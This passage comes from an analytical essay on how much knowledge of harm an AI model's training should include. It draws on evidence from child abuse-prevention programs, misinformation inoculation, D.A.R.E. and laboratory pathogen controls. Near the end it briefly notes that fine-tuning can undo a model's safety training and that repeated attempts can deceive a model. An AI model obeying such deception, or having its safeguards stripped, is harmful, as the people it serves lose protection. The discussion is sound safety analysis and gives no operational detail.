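School programs against sexual abuse are a practical test of this kind of teaching. Walsh, Zwi and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of 24 trials with 5,802 pupils in seven countries in *School-based education programmes for the prevention of child sexual abuse*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that reviews research on health and social care. The programs ranged from a single 45-minute lesson to eight 20-minute lessons on consecutive days. Children learned safety rules, how to distinguish kinds of touches and secrets, and whom to tell. The comparison groups had ordinary lessons or no program.

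| Outcome | Trials | Children | Difference between taught and untaught children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting themselves from a stranger in a staged test | 2 | 102 | About 80% did so, compared with 39% |
| Factual knowledge | 18 | 4,657 | 0.61 standard deviations higher |
| Knowledge applied to invented situations | 11 | 1,688 | 0.45 standard deviations higher |
| Anxiety or fear | 3 | 795 | 0.08 standard deviations lower, which could be chance |
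| Disclosing abuse | 3 | 1,788 | 14 per 1,000, compared with 4 |

A difference of 0.61 standard deviations means the average taught child knew more than about 73 percent of the untaught children. In the trials that tested children again up to six months later, most of the gain remained.

The findings on knowledge are fairly solid, but those on behavior and disclosure are less so. The staged test of behavior involved only 102 children, and its odds ratio of 5.71 has a confidence interval from 1.98 to 16.51, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The disclosure finding is less certain because schools usually teach whole classes together, and classmates resemble each other. More than half of the trials in each pooled analysis ignored this resemblance, which makes results look more certain than they are. When Walsh and colleagues corrected for it, the effect on knowledge remained,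 but the effect on disclosure could have been due to chance.

Nobody knows whether the programs reduce abuse, because no trial adequately measured it. The staged tests also imitated the danger poorly, as Walsh acknowledged in a press release that Therapy Toronto reprinted as *Teaching children in schools about sexual abuse may help them report abuse*. Most abusers are people the child knows, but the tests used unfamiliar actors and research assistants. The review also pooled no results on false alarms, such as a child mistaking a medical examination for abuse.

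The content of the lessons is as important as their effect in deciding what a model should read. Children learned to recognize a suspicious secret without reading any abuser's messages, and an abuser would already know everything on the list of common topics. The programs used films, plays, puppets and role-play to teach children about harm without measurably frightening them.

### Weakened doses of misinformation

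Some psychologists do expose people to a weakened form of the harmful thing. In the early 1960s, William McGuire compared this to vaccination. He and Demetrios Papageorgis had students read strong attacks on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. On a 15-point scale, average agreement was about 12.6 without the attack and 6.6 after it. Agreement after the attack was about 7.4 among students who had first read arguments for the belief, and about 10.3 among those who had first read weak objections with answers.

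So practice with answered objections protected a belief much better than praise of it did. This is consistent with Oser's view of contrast. It also resembles the result of Lu and colleagues, in which harmful scenarios with critiques gave a model some protection and prose about values gave it little or none.

Recent work applies the idea to manipulation in general. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos that explain techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, partly with clips from films and cartoons. They showed some of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, then asked viewers and a comparison group to name the technique in a sample headline. Viewers were right about 5 percentage points more often. That is a small gain from a very short lesson. The test measured only recognition within a day of the lesson, so it doesn't show whether viewers could resist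 the techniques months later.

Such lessons can also make people suspicious of everything, like Plato's wrongdoer. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed studies of games in which players learn to spot fake news by producing it. They measured players' ability to tell true news from false separately from their general tendency to answer "false". The games mostly increased that tendency and did little to improve the ability.

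### When teaching about a harm changes little

The results for drug education are discouraging. In Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), police officers visited American classrooms to explain the dangers of drugs and let pupils practice refusing them. Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994) pooled eight evaluations of the original program. Pupils' knowledge rose by 0.42 standard deviations, not far below the gain in the abuse programs, but their drug use differed from that of other pupils by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

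A later study (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998) followed pupils from 36 Illinois schools for six years and found no lasting benefit overall. Suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. reported slightly more drug use than those who hadn't. This was one subgroup in one study, so it is weak evidence that the lessons backfired, while their lack of benefit is much better established. D.A.R.E. has since replaced that curriculum.

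The difference between the two kinds of program probably comes from what children have to do. A child who learns about abuse already wants it to stop, and has to notice what someone else is doing and tell an adult. Both kinds of lesson improved knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the problem in drug education, since a teenager can pass a test on the effects of drugs and still want to try them.

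Lee and colleagues' model could represent toxicity but still produced it until preference training changed its output. This is a problem for anyone who expects a model to behave well because it understands harm. Later training can use a model's ability to recognize harm, but that ability may not improve its behavior by itself.

### Professional knowledge and what it costs

Professionals who protect people need far more detailed knowledge than schoolchildren do, much of it about how things go wrong. *Negative Knowledge* (Gartmeier, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) applies Oser's idea to the workplace. It repeats a story about a doctor in a Nepalese hospital who introduced visiting physicians to "Seven easy ways to kill a newborn infant (without even trying)", such as feeding the baby buffalo milk or examining it with unwashed hands. Each item describes a fatal mistake, and reversing it gives a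 safety rule. A murderer would learn very little from the list, because it covers accidents on a busy ward.

Gartmeier and colleagues argue that such knowledge makes experts more confident and faster, and helps them reflect on their work. They also count knowing the gaps in one's own knowledge as such knowledge, which for a model would mean recognizing an unfamiliar question and declining it. Their argument is mainly theoretical. The best evidence for it is that companies that discuss errors openly tend to perform better, but Gartmeier and colleagues accept that this can't be generalized to individuals.

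Other professions study deliberate harm. A fraud investigator has to know how criminals move money this year, because last year's methods may no longer work. A child-protection worker has to know how an abuser gains a family's trust. Content moderators view harmful material directly, sometimes hundreds of items in a shift.

Acquiring this knowledge harms many of them. Brian Bride (2007) surveyed 282 social workers in the southern United States and found that about 15 percent had enough symptoms from hearing about their clients' traumas to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. This harm is a good reason to have software review more of the material, which requires software that can recognize it. It is also a reason not to assume that more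 exposure makes a better moderator, since tired and distressed people make mistakes.

### Who learns what

None of these professions gives everyone the same knowledge. Roughly, the division looks like this:

| Harm | What the public learns | What a few people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of children | Warning signs and whom to tell | Case files, seized messages and images |
| Payment fraud | What a scam message looks like | Current cash-out routes, the bank's detection rules |
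| Counterfeit money | How a genuine note looks and feels | Printing plates, inks and special paper |
| Dangerous pathogens | Symptoms, hygiene, when to call a doctor | Live samples and some laboratory methods |

People can begin learning to recognize counterfeit money by studying genuine notes. The European Central Bank advises people to feel, look at and tilt a banknote, which they can do without ever having seen a forgery. This works because genuine notes are all alike. Honest messages from couriers vary much more, so a customer who has studied only those would find the parcel scam harder to recognize.

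Laboratories enforce the division most strictly. In the United States, anyone who works with the pathogens on a federal list, which includes the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, needs a legitimate reason and must pass an FBI security check. Laboratories must lock up the pathogens and record who has access to them. Nurses and family doctors learn to recognize the diseases without meeting these requirements.

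Vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the conclusion.

The boundary is also much firmer for materials than for knowledge. Two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011, an American advisory board first recommended that they publish their conclusions but omit the details others would need to repeat the work. The board changed its position the next year, after the researchers revised their papers, and both were published. One argument for publishing was that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Also, nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the people who needed them.

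That case is hard to divide neatly because a list of mutations helps both the official who monitors a virus and the person who wants to build one. These professions generally teach many people to recognize threats and share operational detail with only a few, but they can't always separate the two. When they can't, someone has to decide whether the warning is useful enough to justify the risk of releasing the detail.

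### How people and models differ

A person who learns about harm already has motives that affect how they use the knowledge. A child-protection worker usually chose the job to help children, and would lose it and perhaps go to prison for misusing case files. Post-training can make a model behave as if it had similar concerns, but no court can punish the model, and someone with a copy of it can undo the training in an afternoon with a few hundred examples.

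Copying a model adds risk even if nobody modifies it. A vetted virologist who turns criminal is limited by their own time and by restricted access to samples. Thousands of copies of a stolen or downloaded model can run at once, but the model has no samples and can't physically handle them, so controls on materials still protect people from misuse of the information it contains.

Another difference is how many times people can try to deceive a model. Suppose a bank employee would be fooled by one in every 100,000 dishonest callers. Few employees will ever hear from that many, and one who has just turned down a caller will be on guard if the same person calls back with a new story. A model with the same error rate would be fooled an average of ten times in a million attempts, and unless the provider keeps track of earlier attempts, the model will have no record of them.

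These differences make dangerous knowledge riskier in a model than in a trusted person, which supports restricting models' access to operational detail at least as strictly as laboratories restrict their staff's. Developers can also decide what a model reads from the start of training, whereas schools can't control everything a child hears.

Other differences between people and models weaken the case for keeping a model ignorant of harm. A child who hears one story about an abuser understands it using everything she already knows about fear, trust and being small. A model has only text, and may need many more examples to understand as much. Developers therefore can't learn from the school trials how much material about harm a model needs, or whether any of it must be raw. A public assistant also advises people in all sorts of trouble, so it needs to recognize more harms than any one child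 or professional does.

Someone who compares training a model to raising a child has a good reply to most of the objections about copying and tampering. The comparison only concerns learning to recognize harm, and an attacker would gain little from taking that ability. Even a thousand stolen copies of a model that can tell a worried mother why an adult's secrecy is alarming would give an abuser next to nothing. The human examples also favor restricting operational detail, since nobody who teaches children about abuse thinks they should learn how to commit it.

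The reply is weaker where recognizing and producing are hard to separate. A girl who learns to spot a groomer's tricks doesn't start talking like one, but a model trained to predict a groomer's messages also gets better at writing them. How much this matters depends on how useful the skill would be to an attacker. Models seem to need little training to relearn style-like behavior, so a model that has picked some up along with recognition gives an attacker little that a short fine-tuning run wouldn't. Lessons like those in the school programs, which describe and explain the tricks, would also give the model fewer of the groomer's own words to imitate.
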